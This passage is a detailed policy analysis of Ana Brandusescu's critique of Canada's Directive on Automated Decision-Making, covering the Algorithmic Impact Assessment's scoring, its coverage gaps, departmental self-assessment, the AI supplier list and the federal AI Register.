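# Ana Brandusescu's Assessment of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and Its Algorithmic Impact Assessment

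## What the Directive and its impact assessment require

Ana Brandusescu researches AI governance at McGill University in Montreal, where she was a professor of practice from 2019 to 2021 and then a researcher working with Renée Sieber. Since 2021, first alone and later with Sieber, she has criticised the Canadian federal government's rules for its own use of software that makes or supports decisions about people. She argues that the rules cover too little, leave departments to assess their own systems, and give the public little say.

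The Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive) took effect in April 2019 and binds federal institutions. Departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire, for each system the Directive covers, and the score determines which safeguards the system needs. The Treasury Board Secretariat, a central federal department, writes the Directive, maintains the AIA and reviews both.

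### Binding on departments, but not a statute

The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issues the Directive under a broader government policy on digital services. When consulting on an earlier review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said that a Treasury Board directive "sets mandatory requirements for how federal government organizations must operate." The Treasury Board can issue or rewrite the Directive without a vote in Parliament.

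Enforcement also stays inside government. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that fails to comply faces any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board thinks appropriate. There is no fixed penalty and no outside regulator to impose one. A department that cannot meet a particular requirement can ask an internal panel, the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, for an exception.

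According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions have to comply with the directive. Some bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency, are not covered because of their founding statutes. For the institutions that are covered, the duties apply to any automated decision system, meaning software that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is a government decision that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit, admit someone to Canada or investigate someone's conduct. The software need not use AI, and the duties apply even when an official makes the final decision. They do not apply to systems still in testing, or to systems that date from before April 2020 and have not changed significantly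 since.

### The duties, from first design to appeal

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised the duties several times, most recently in a fourth review. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the proposed wording beside the 2023 text. The timetable in its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* set publication of the new version for late spring 2025. The May 2026 guidance in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* cites a second reporting duty and a duty to approve each update of an AIA, both of which first appeared in the 2024 draft. The clauses on legal advice and gender analysis have different numbers in the guidance than in the draft, so the drafters evidently added or moved provisions before publication.

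The responsible official is normally an assistant deputy minister, a senior civil servant who runs a branch of a department. That official's team completes the AIA questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers describe what the team built. The department must publish the final results on the federal Open Government Portal in both official languages. It must also consult its lawyers before developing or buying the system, and revisit the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

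The department must also notify the people affected, in plain language and through every channel it uses to deliver the service, that an automated system will make or assist the decision. The 2023 text required this notice only from level II upward on a four-level scale of impact, while the 2024 draft extended it to every level. The department must publish a general explanation of how the system works and, from level II upward, give an individual explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that the individual explanation cover the main factors behind the system's output, such as the weights in a scoring formula, and how officers used that output.

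The department tests the data and the underlying model for unintended bias before launch and monitors the system's outcomes afterward. The 2024 draft added accuracy and human rights to the tests. It also required departments to log complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, and to act on what they learn from the log. If a company owns the software, the government must keep the right to inspect and test it, and to let outsiders audit it.

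The Directive requires peer review, an expert check of the system, from level II up. The department chooses reviewers from categories that include academics, researchers at non-governmental organisations, contractors and other public servants. It publishes either the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. Reviewers must hold a security clearance or be able to get one, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

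Finally, the department has to tell people how they can challenge the decision. The 2023 text required only "any applicable recourse options," and the draft added that these options should be timely, effective and easy to access.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed that a senior official sign a summary of how a system meets the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The draft let the Secretariat recommend actions to departments but gave it no power to block a system based on that summary. The draft also dropped several existing provisions, including the duties to release custom source code that the government owns and to plan for system outages, the section on consequences for non-compliance, and the clause that expressly excluded Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General.

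### How the AIA turns answers into a level

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in an older version. Each answer carries points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat weights each question by how much risk it introduces or reduces.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | **65** | **169** |
| Project (reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority) | 10 | 22 |
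| System (capabilities, who built it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (explainability, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (type of decision) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (rights, health, income, reversibility) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, security, bias) | 16 | 55 |
| **Mitigation** | **41** | **77** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking (data quality, procedural fairness, privacy) | 37 | 67 |

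Impact and data together account for 107 of the 169 risk points and the algorithm itself for only 15, which suggests that the Secretariat sees more danger in what a system does and the data it uses than in how it works. A simple formula that handles sensitive data about people's livelihoods can therefore get a higher risk score than a sophisticated model doing something trivial. During the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the AIA tool* proposed adding questions about whether the system would affect groups such as Indigenous Peoples or persons with disabilities, and whether clients, the media, auditors or parliamentary committees had already raised problems with the existing service.

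The scoring has four steps:

1. Add up the points from the risk questions. This is the raw impact score.
2. Add up the points from the mitigation questions. This is the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score. If it is 80% or more, subtract 15% of the raw score.
4. Express the current score as a percentage of the maximum and read off the impact level.

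If *R* is the raw score and *M* is the mitigation score, the current score is *R* when *M* < 0.8 × 77 = 61.6, and 0.85*R* otherwise. A department with 61 mitigation points therefore gets no reduction, while one with 62 gets the same 15% reduction as one with the maximum 77.

Consultations are worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that scores zero on them can still reach 67 points, or 87%, and receive the full deduction.

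The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. For mitigation questions this is cautious, because a department gets no credit for a precaution it cannot confirm. For risk questions it has the opposite effect, because an unknown risk is scored as a low one. Departments should have documents ready to support their answers on request, which offers some protection, but a department can still get a lower risk score by knowing less about its system.

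The resulting percentage places the system at one of four levels. The score ranges below are current, and the safeguards are from the November 2024 draft.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also directs people to the published explanation | As level III |
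| Explanation | General, published | General, plus an individual one with each refusal | As level II | As level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone; staff can override it | As level I | A human decides | A human decides |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head (the department's top civil servant) | Treasury Board |

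Most of this was already in the 2023 text, including the rule that a human must decide at levels III and IV. The main differences are at the lower levels, where the 2023 text required no notice at level I and no specific approval at levels I and II. From level II up, both versions also require a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how the system might affect people differently by gender, age, disability, race and similar factors.

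### A worked example

In an invented example, a department builds software that rates applications for a small-business grant and recommends approval or refusal. Its answers to the risk questions give a raw score of 88 out of 169 points, or 52%, which puts the system at level III. Its mitigation answers earn 62 out of 77 points, just over 80%, which triggers the 15% deduction. The current score is then 0.85 × 88 = 74.8 points, or 44% of the maximum, and the system drops to level II.

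The biggest loss at level II is the level III requirement that an official make the final decision on each grant. The software may decide alone, with staff checking quality and able to override it. The deputy head no longer has to approve the launch. The 2024 draft required only the assistant deputy minister's approval, and the 2023 text did not specifically require anyone's. The draft also required only general training for staff, instead of the recurring technical training required at level III. Level II still requires peer review by one expert, a gender analysis and an individual explanation for refused applicants.

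So a department can move a system out of the group where a human must decide by describing its own precautions well enough. On the current figures, any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 points, roughly 51% to 59%, falls from level III to level II if it earns the deduction. With the same deduction, a system with a raw score between 76% and 88% falls from level IV to level III and no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval or a second reviewer. A system with the maximum raw score stays at level IV because the deduction leaves it at 85%, still above the threshold.

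The deduction depends on what the department reports in the questionnaire. Adding the required safeguards afterwards does not lower the level, and the department would have to complete a new AIA to change it.

Published AIA scores are in points, not percentages. In an AIA for one of its systems, the federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, 2023), recorded a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. The system got no deduction, so its current score was also 52, which put it at level II. A reader who took the 52 as a percentage would wrongly place the system at level III.

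### The case for the design

Under the AIA, every department answers the same questions and is held to the same thresholds. Without a common method, each would have to decide for itself which systems are risky, and a department eager to automate would be tempted to understate the risk. The assessment also starts at the design stage, when a system is still easy to change, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to complete it with a multidisciplinary team. A programme manager who has never considered whether a decision is reversible, or who might be worse off because of it, has to do so before the software is built.

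Scaling the safeguards to the risk makes the scheme workable. If a tool that sorts routine paperwork needed two outside reviewers and the Treasury Board's approval, departments would either give up on useful automation or look for ways around the rules. Few people would object to lighter treatment for a system whose effects are brief and easy to reverse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says it excludes research and experimentation for a similar reason, to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging them from exploring the technology. The Directive still covers more than a law aimed only at AI might, because it also applies to simple rule-based software and to systems that only give an officer a score.

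A department must also publish its answers, which journalists, researchers and the people affected can then read. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Funding in Canada* (2021), Brandusescu reports an argument by Michael Karlin, who worked on the Directive at the Treasury Board Secretariat, that this transparency would deter departments from cutting corners. The argument is sensible. Even without an outside regulator, the scheme could have some force because an official who signs a careless assessment risks public embarrassment.

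However, the deterrent depends on how much the public can see. A published AIA shows how a department rated its system, but readers also need to know enough about the system to judge whether the rating is fair. In the assessment that recorded 52 points, IRCC noted that it might not disclose the system's rules to the public, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. That may well be justified, since applicants who knew the rules could game them. But if IRCC withheld the rules, outsiders could check how it calculated the score without being able to examine the rules it was scoring.

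## Who is covered and who does the assessing

Brandusescu first criticized the Directive in *Politique et financement de l'intelligence artificielle au Canada* (2021), the French edition of her McGill report, which is mostly about where public spending on AI goes and who has a say in it. She concluded that the money goes mainly to private companies and to university research that serves them. She discussed the Directive and the AIA as the government's main safeguards, and objected to their scope and to who does the assessing.

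### Interviews and spending records

Between March and June 2020, Brandusescu interviewed 53 people based in Canada, including public servants, industry analysts, lawyers, academics and human rights advocates. She started with people she knew and asked them to suggest others. She also attended public meetings and read government documents. She searched the federal open data portal by keyword and found 1,322 AI grants and contributions between September 2007 and June 2020. They were worth about $1.1 billion, and 72% of the money went to for-profit organisations. She also collected the federal contracts of the 89 companies then on the government's list of suppliers pre-qualified to bid for AI work.

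The spending records support Brandusescu's conclusions about who gets public money, but they cannot show whether the Directive works. To assess that, she relied on the text of the rules and on her interviews. Her interviewees included two people who had helped design the AIA, Karlin and Ashley Casovan, who by then ran an organisation called AI Global. Because of the April 2020 cutoff, the interviews took place just before and during the Directive's first three months of practical effect, so interviewees could judge the design of the rules but had almost no record of their use to go on. The interviews are evidence that informed people had these worries, but Brandusescu tends to report what "interviewees" thought without saying how many.

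### Provinces, cities and companies

Brandusescu objects that the Directive does not bind provincial or municipal governments, and that federal policy gives no clear direction on how companies should use automated decision systems. In The Logic's *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group* (2021), a news story about her report, she complained that large sums were going to the industry while "we do not have any clear regulatory frameworks."

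Her main example comes from Quebec, where the provincial health and social services ministry required youth protection services to use software that she describes as AI. Its reports sometimes contradicted the clinical judgement of caseworkers, who had usually spent close to 15 hours with the child, the parents and other professionals. The software wrongly rated one child's case as needing no further human intervention, and the child died. Brandusescu writes that the error led to the death, but the CBC story she cites has a more cautious headline, which is that the software "played role in toddler's death."

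This is a provincial case from Quebec, so even a much stricter Directive could not have prevented it. The Treasury Board issues the Directive under the Financial Administration Act, which gives it authority over federal departments, while the provinces run their own youth protection services. The software was also in use before the cutoff that applies to federal systems, since CBC published its story in November 2019.

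The case supports Brandusescu's broader complaint that Canada has no AI strategy for all its levels of government. Under rules like the current federal ones, the Quebec ministry would have had to assess the software's effects on children and publish the results before using it. That might still not have been enough, because people tend to treat a computer's output as objective. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies warn in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that this tendency, called automation bias, can distort a decision even when a human makes it. They worked on AI policy at the Treasury Board Secretariat and wrote the report for a consultation, so it gives their team's position and not the government's official view.

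The federal government can offer its rules to the provinces but cannot impose them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lets anyone reuse the AIA under an open licence, and Bitar and colleagues report that public bodies in other jurisdictions have drawn on the Directive. Brandusescu found some interest among city governments, which often lack the money to develop their own AI policies. A city that adopts the AIA can stop using it at any time, and it was unclear how the AIA would work outside the federal government.

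Brandusescu was right that the Directive leaves out private companies, but amending it could not have fixed this, because the Treasury Board can only instruct the government's own departments. Parliament can regulate much of what companies do. The government proposed a law for them, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), but the bill died before Parliament passed it.

### Federal systems outside the Directive

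The Directive also leaves out some federal systems with serious effects on people, which Brandusescu discusses less. It exempts national security systems, a broad category whose risks vary widely. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks departments that use these systems for administrative decisions to follow every requirement they can without harming national security. It suggests that they could publish an AIA in some cases, because the questionnaire is designed to avoid revealing sensitive information. A department that ignores this advice does not breach the Directive. The Directive also does not cover the Canadian Armed Forces, because they do not count as a department under the Financial Administration Act, although the Department of National Defence does.

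The exemption for systems from before April 2020 should shrink over time. An old system comes under the Directive when a department upgrades the system's analytical abilities, uses it on a different group of people or uses it to support a new service. Security patches, a move to cloud hosting and retraining that does not significantly affect what the system can do are not enough to bring it under the Directive. A department can therefore keep an old system outside the rules indefinitely if it leaves the system's functions unchanged.

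In her 2021 report, Brandusescu gives the April 2020 date without criticism and does not address national security when discussing the Directive. In March 2022, she asked the House of Commons ethics committee, which was studying facial recognition, for a public registry of government AI, especially AI used for law enforcement and national security. She did not mention the Directive's exemption, but such a registry would reveal systems that the exemption now allows departments to keep out of public view.

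Brandusescu also asked for a public registry of free software trials. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had offered its software to Canadian police without a contract, so no procurement check took place. The Directive may not cover such trials, because it applies to systems that departments have "developed or procured," and a free trial is arguably neither. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does treat a pilot as real use if its results contribute to decisions about real people, so the Directive ought to cover a free trial that meets this condition. But the official responsible for compliance has to know about the trial, and Brandusescu told the committee that governments sometimes do not know that a software package includes facial recognition.

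The government's own staff agreed that the Directive's scope was narrow, but for different reasons. At the time, the Directive covered only services to people outside government. Bitar and colleagues were concerned that this left out public servants and job applicants, after media reports that federal recruiters had used automated systems to shortlist candidates for executive jobs. They pointed to Amazon's experimental hiring software, which was trained on a decade of mostly male résumés and marked down qualifications associated with women. They also found the wording confusing. The Directive referred to systems that "recommend or make" a decision, and some departments concluded that systems with a smaller role were exempt. The staff proposed replacing "recommend" with "support" to make clear that the Directive covered even a tool that only reads text in an applicant's documents.

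In April 2023 the government extended the Directive to internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), existing systems had a year to meet the new requirements and new ones had six months. The fourth review proposed extending the Directive to Agents of Parliament as well.

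These were real improvements, and the 2023 change closed a gap that Brandusescu's 2021 report had not identified. But they don't address her complaint about provinces, cities and companies or her later concern about secrecy in national security. The fourth review moved partway toward the complete ban on facial recognition that she wanted. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed a list of unacceptable uses of AI, including real-time facial recognition in public spaces, "with limited exceptions" where the benefit outweighs the risk. It planned to put the list in a separate directive on digital services.

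In her 2022 evidence, she also complained about how the government reviews the Directive. The Treasury Board Secretariat was supposed to review it every six months, but she said the public was still waiting for a review due the year before. The government responded by changing the interval to two years. Bitar and colleagues had argued that the six-month timetable was unworkable because the amendments from the first review alone took over 18 months to finalise, and constant reviewing left the team little time to help departments comply. Their argument is fair, but the longer interval also means the public waits longer for each review.

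### Companies on the supplier list

Brandusescu's criticism of self-assessment starts from a mistake about who completes the AIA. The Directive assigns the questionnaire, which at the time had 48 risk questions and 33 mitigation questions, to a senior official in the department that will use the system. Brandusescu describes it as meant for companies that design AI systems. Her own report includes a hint of the mistake, since Karlin was talking about departments when he told her that transparency would deter corner-cutting.

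In January 2019, the government launched a list of pre-qualified suppliers so it could buy AI faster. Companies on the list could separately commit to the AIA, and 45 of the 89 had done so by November 2020. Brandusescu points out that the government encouraged this commitment but could not enforce it.

One of the 45 was Palantir, an American data analytics company. It is the main evidence for the third of Brandusescu's four findings, that companies linked to human rights abuses can get onto the list and commit to the AIA. She cites a 2020 briefing by Amnesty International's American branch on two systems that Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which used them to identify and track migrants and asylum seekers and to carry out arrests and workplace raids. Amnesty judged that Palantir may well have contributed to human rights violations. According to Brandusescu, Palantir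 still met the criteria for committing to the AIA because it had adopted an internal ethics framework. By contrast, Element AI, a Montreal company that promoted responsible AI, had been on the list for almost two years without making the commitment.

Casovan explained to Brandusescu that a company like Palantir can apply through its Canadian branch and say that its conduct elsewhere is a separate matter. Casovan added that the AIA was never designed as a step in procurement.

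The difference between a company's commitment and a department's assessment weakens Brandusescu's argument in two ways. First, a department that buys a system covered by the Directive has to complete an AIA even if the supplier never made the commitment, so the figure of 45 out of 89 does not mean that half of the government's AI suppliers escape assessment. Second, only the company's commitment is voluntary. Brandusescu's statement to the House of Commons committee that much AI regulation is "essentially a volunteer activity" was therefore true of the companies on the list but not of federal departments.

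Brandusescu's objection to the supplier list itself still holds. The AIA rates one system in one setting, so even an honest and careful department could give a low score to a harmless product from a company with a terrible record. The AIA therefore cannot screen suppliers, and the supplier list did not screen out Palantir either. Palantir also benefited from being listed, because it could present itself as committed to a government tool for responsible AI without having a single system assessed. The practical harm is limited, since a place on the list does not guarantee a contract and departments are free to buy elsewhere, but departments can still take a listing as a sign that the government considers a company suitable.

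In 2022 Brandusescu asked the government to take Palantir off the supplier list, which had grown to about 105 companies. The fourth review did not deal with the list. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat came closest by proposing an AIA question about the names of the developer and the product. That would help journalists and researchers trace a supplier, but it would not require anyone to check the supplier's human rights record.

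Companies can also influence a department's AIA. A department that buys finished software may depend on the seller to explain how it works, and the Secretariat encourages departments to talk to vendors while filling in the questionnaire. The Directive gives departments some means of checking what vendors tell them. The version that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) published in the same year as Brandusescu's report already required departments to obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary software they used. But a department can have the software without understanding it, and Brandusescu told the committee that without more expertise of its own, the government could not be certain that its agencies knew what they were buying.

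### Departments assessing themselves

The department that wants a system decides, through its own answers to the assessment, how much scrutiny the system gets. This criticism is simpler and, if anything, stronger than one that also involves the companies.

In the 2021 report, it is mainly the interviewees who raise this worry. Some feared that the AIA would become a rubber stamp. Petra Molnar, a lawyer who had co-written a critical study of automated decisions in Canada's immigration system, asked who would decide what mattered if the AIA had no meaningful system of accountability, monitoring and redress. Brandusescu made the point herself in 2022, when she told the House of Commons committee that self-regulation, "for example, in the form of algorithmic impact assessments," can be insufficient.

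The Secretariat's own staff accepted much of this. Bitar and colleagues noted that project leads complete and release the AIA, and that the public would benefit if someone outside the project checked their descriptions of the system. They also found that departments had published some AIAs only after the systems were in use.

Their remedy was to strengthen peer review. At the time, the Directive did not say when the review should happen or require departments to publish anything about it. The 2023 amendments required them to publish the findings before launch. The staff preferred to require only a summary because reviewers may have to sign non-disclosure agreements to see a company's source code. The government had no experience with reviews of this kind, according to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, and two of the university's professors, Kelly Bronson and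 Jason Millar, wrote a report in 2020 on how to do them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat drew on their report for its guide to peer review, published in January 2025, almost six years after the Directive took effect.

In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat went further and proposed that reviewers examine the AIA and its supporting documents as well as the system. This is the most direct response to the criticism of self-assessment, because someone other than the person who wrote the department's answers would examine them. For example, an expert who thought a department had understated the effects on applicants could say so before launch, and the public could read at least a summary of the review.

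However, the department picks its own reviewer, and nothing obliges it to follow the reviewer's advice. Whether a system gets peer reviewed also depends on the score that the review is supposed to check. Level I systems get no review, so if a department wrongly rates a system at level I, no expert will correct it. The deduction for mitigation measures makes this more likely. On the current scale, a system with a raw score between 44 and 49 points starts at level II, but it drops to level I and needs no review if the department earns the 15% deduction.

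The other changes in the fourth review, such as the signed compliance summary, mostly make it clearer who is responsible. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries. An official who has to sign may read the answers more carefully, but the signer is normally the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme and wants the system. The Secretariat has also been reluctant to punish anyone. Breaking Treasury Board rules can lead to anything from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but at the time of the third review, Bitar and colleagues reported that the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action over the Directive.

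Brandusescu argued that the government could require a review before it uses an automated decision system, much as universities can require an ethics review before researchers begin a study on people. A university ethics board can stop a study, whereas the Directive's peer reviewers can only advise. At level IV, the Treasury Board does have the power to stop a system, because it has to approve it, but a system reaches that level only if the department's own answers to the assessment put it there.

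## How many assessments are published and what they show

Brandusescu and Sieber's article on the AIA, "Design versus reality", appeared in the journal *Digital Society* in August 2025. The public can only judge the assessments that departments publish, and counting those is much easier than working out how many there should be.

### From one assessment to at least 27

In February 2021, ten months after the April 2020 cutoff for older systems, the Globe and Mail reported that the government had only one AIA to show, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. When Borthwick (2021) asked about this for *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, the Treasury Board replied that institutions are responsible for publishing their own results on the Open Government Portal, and that further assessments would appear there "as more AIAs become available."

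Both parts of the reply were true, since departments have the duty to publish and they later published more. Only new or substantially changed systems needed an AIA, and few may have launched in ten months, which would help explain the low number. Carole Piovesan, a privacy and AI lawyer, told Borthwick that use of the AIA would probably grow as governments replaced old systems. But the Treasury Board did not say how many systems already needed an AIA and lacked one.

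The Globe also found that the Department of National Defence had used two AI-based hiring services in a campaign to recruit executives without completing an AIA or a privacy assessment. In 2024 a spokesperson told the Canadian Press about what appear to be the same two services. One shortlisted candidates for interviews, and the other assessed their personality, cognitive ability and "social acumen" and matched them to profiles. The programme ended in March 2021.

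National Defence said it had not completed an AIA because AI did not make the final hiring decisions. That is not a valid reason, because a tool that picks who gets an interview helps officials decide. The department could have made the better argument that the Directive did not extend to hiring until April 2023. So National Defence may not have broken the rules, but it seems to have misunderstood them. The same project would need an AIA today. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications professor at Concordia University, asked Borthwick who ultimately decides which systems get an assessment, and in this case the department did.

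Departments had published 18 AIAs by April 2024, according to *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, a Canadian Press story carried by CTV News. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, put the number at 22 that August. The Government of Canada's Open Government Portal has at least five later ones, the most recent from March 2026, so the total is at least 27, assuming no department has withdrawn any. Since early 2021, the roughly 97 covered institutions have together published about one AIA every two or three months.

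The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat files its blank questionnaire, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019), in the same collection as the completed ones, so a count of the portal's records could be one too high.

### What departments have published

The table lists 14 of the published AIAs. Five come from IRCC.

| Released | Department | What the system is for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Public Health Agency of Canada | Recognising proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN |
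| January 2022 | IRCC | Sorting temporary visa applications from overseas |
| December 2022 | Veterans Affairs Canada | A mental health benefit |
| December 2022 | IRCC | Processing privately sponsored refugee applications |
| September 2023 | IRCC | Work permits for graduates and other applicants in Canada |
| November 2023 | IRCC | Work permits under a youth exchange programme |
| February 2024 | Treasury Board Secretariat | A staffing pilot called Knockri |
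| March 2024 | Royal Canadian Mounted Police | Classifying child sexual exploitation images |
| April 2024 | Public Services and Procurement Canada | Clearing a backlog of pay cases |
| November 2024 | Canada Border Services Agency | Remote reporting by smartphone, with facial recognition |
| December 2024 | Royal Canadian Mounted Police | Transcribing and translating speech |
| June 2025 | Employment and Social Development Canada | Inspecting employers of temporary foreign workers |
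| August 2025 | IRCC | Facial recognition for passports |
| March 2026 | The federal HR and pay programme | A virtual assistant for pay cases |

Many of these systems matter a great deal to the people they affect. The Government of Canada's records include tools for refugee sponsorship and hiring, and the police have also published assessments. Departments now publish AIAs for systems that serve their own staff as well. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026) covers a pay assistant.

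Researchers have also used published AIAs. For *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada*, Daly (2023) combined them with searches of departments' websites to map the government's use of AI. Without the AIAs, Daly would have had to rely much more on what departments chose to put on their websites. Daly concluded that the truth, at least for the moment, lay somewhere between the dystopian and utopian accounts.

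Scores are hard to compare because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed the number of questions several times. It also kept the previous version of the questionnaire available until the end of 2025 while departments moved to the new one. A score of 50 points in 2021 and the same score in 2026 may therefore come from different questions and different maximums. Readers need to know which version a department used before they conclude that one system is riskier than another.

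Travellers used the ArriveCAN app to submit their information when entering Canada during the pandemic. According to the Government of Canada, the Public Health Agency of Canada released the AIA for the app's proof-of-vaccination recognition on October 27, 2021, as a PDF for ordinary readers and a JSON file that researchers can process by computer. A traveller can learn from such an AIA that the software exists, which agency is responsible for it, and how the agency rated the effects of a decision and the ease of reversing it.

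But a department answers the questions before launch, so its answers are mostly predictions. A traveller would need results from actual use to find out how often the software rejected a genuine certificate, or whether it did worse with certificates from some countries.

### The tracking register

The count of 18 made news in April 2024 because Joanna Redden, an associate professor at Western University in Ontario, had compiled a much longer list, the Tracking Automated Governance (TAG) register. It contained 303 automated tools, of which federal agencies used 95%, or about 288. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) credits the register to Redden, Sananda Sahoo, Effie Sapuridis, Janet Allen and JP Mann. The register took two years to assemble from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information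 requests.

The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* used the total of 303 to criticise AIDA for leaving out the government's own systems. Reporters asked the government why it had published so few AIAs, and a spokesperson replied that the Directive focuses on AI "with direct impact on individuals or businesses" and that many federal uses have no such impact.

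Some of the listed tools do not help anyone decide whether a person gets a benefit or a visa. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency scans a social network for sightings of invasive species, Fisheries and Oceans Canada looks for marine mammals in aerial and satellite images, and the navy tested a voice assistant for relaying commands to ships. The Canada Revenue Agency's tool for predicting how a court would rule in a tax case bears more directly on people's interests, but the Directive does not bind that agency.

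Other entries describe systems that might need an AIA. At the Office of the Superintendent of Bankruptcy, for example, AI flags filings that suggest a debtor may not be complying with the rules, and analysts then evaluate the flagged cases. A decision to investigate someone can be an administrative decision, so whether this system needs an AIA depends on when the office introduced it and what the analysts do with the flags.

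IRCC told the Canadian Press that its automated systems cannot reject an application or recommend rejection. National Defence's excuse is similar, but IRCC has still published AIAs for several of its tools. IRCC is right to treat the Directive as covering these tools, because an approval is also a decision, and an applicant whom the software does not approve may have to wait longer for an officer.

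The TAG register cannot settle the doubtful cases. Redden told CTV News that the available information often does not show when or why a department introduced a system, what data the system uses, or whether it is still running. Some projects had already ended, including one at the Public Health Agency of Canada that searched social media for warning signs of suicide. Redden argued that the government should keep better track of its AI.

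### The government's own register

The government published its own list of AI systems on November 28, 2025. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes a register of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to tools in everyday use. The AI Register leaves out AI in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. It partly meets Brandusescu's 2022 request for a public registry of government AI.

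The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes its *Government of Canada AI Register (Minimum Viable Product)* (2025) as an early version meant to gather feedback. It says staff assembled the register from existing documents, including AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The register includes systems that departments no longer use, and only some institutions added pilots. Some entries are incomplete.

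The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* had promised that the AI Register would cover how each model was trained, how success was measured and what the department had done about bias. The early version has no columns for these. According to Scassa in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, its columns include each system's purpose, developer, status and data sources, whether it relies on personal data, and whether users are told about it. The consultation on improvements ran from January to March 2026, and the government planned to report on the responses that fall.

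Scassa also suggested linking each entry in the AI Register to its AIA, or at least recording whether the department had done one. Scassa noted that departments are supposed to post their AIAs on the portal and that some AIAs are there. Links would help someone who finds a worrying system in the register see how the department assessed it.

Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), which prepared the responsible minister for questions in Parliament that June, cites the AI Register as the way the government provides transparency about AI. The note mentions compliance with the Directive but does not give the number of published AIAs.

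### What the AI Register leaves out

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the AI Register. They counted the answers in its columns, then coded the written descriptions using a framework for studying how algorithms, office procedures and officials' judgement work together in government. One researcher did the first round of coding and discussed the results with the other three. The team studied what departments wrote about their systems and did not test the systems.

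| Finding | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| For internal use | 86% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Built in-house | 43.3% |
| Built by outside vendors | 38.1% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |
| Data practices not specified | 24.4% |

Microsoft was the largest vendor, with 46 systems. The system that the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 collections of personal information, the most of any system.

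Das and colleagues found that departments wrote far more about what their systems could do than about the people using them. Few entries explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. Some departments openly described their systems as pilots, but others wrote only about speed and accuracy, even for error-prone work. For example, in the entry for a tool that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers, the department emphasises reliability and writes little about poor images or new kinds of fraud. Das and colleagues conclude that the AI Register lets people see government AI without giving them a way to contest it.

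The numbers are more reliable than the interpretation because most of them come straight from the AI Register's columns. The interpretation relies on coding that depended on the researchers' judgement, and they did not measure how consistently different people would apply it. A department that does not mention training may still train its staff well, since the AI Register has no column for training and the Secretariat filled the register with information that departments had supplied for other purposes. The missing column fits Das and colleagues' main argument that whoever chooses the columns decides what the public can hold the government to account for.

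Systems counted in the 86% as internal can still affect people outside government. Employment and Social Development Canada has a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who decide whether an employer may hire foreign workers. Only officers use the tool, but the decisions it informs affect employers and workers.

### Why the counts do not give a compliance rate

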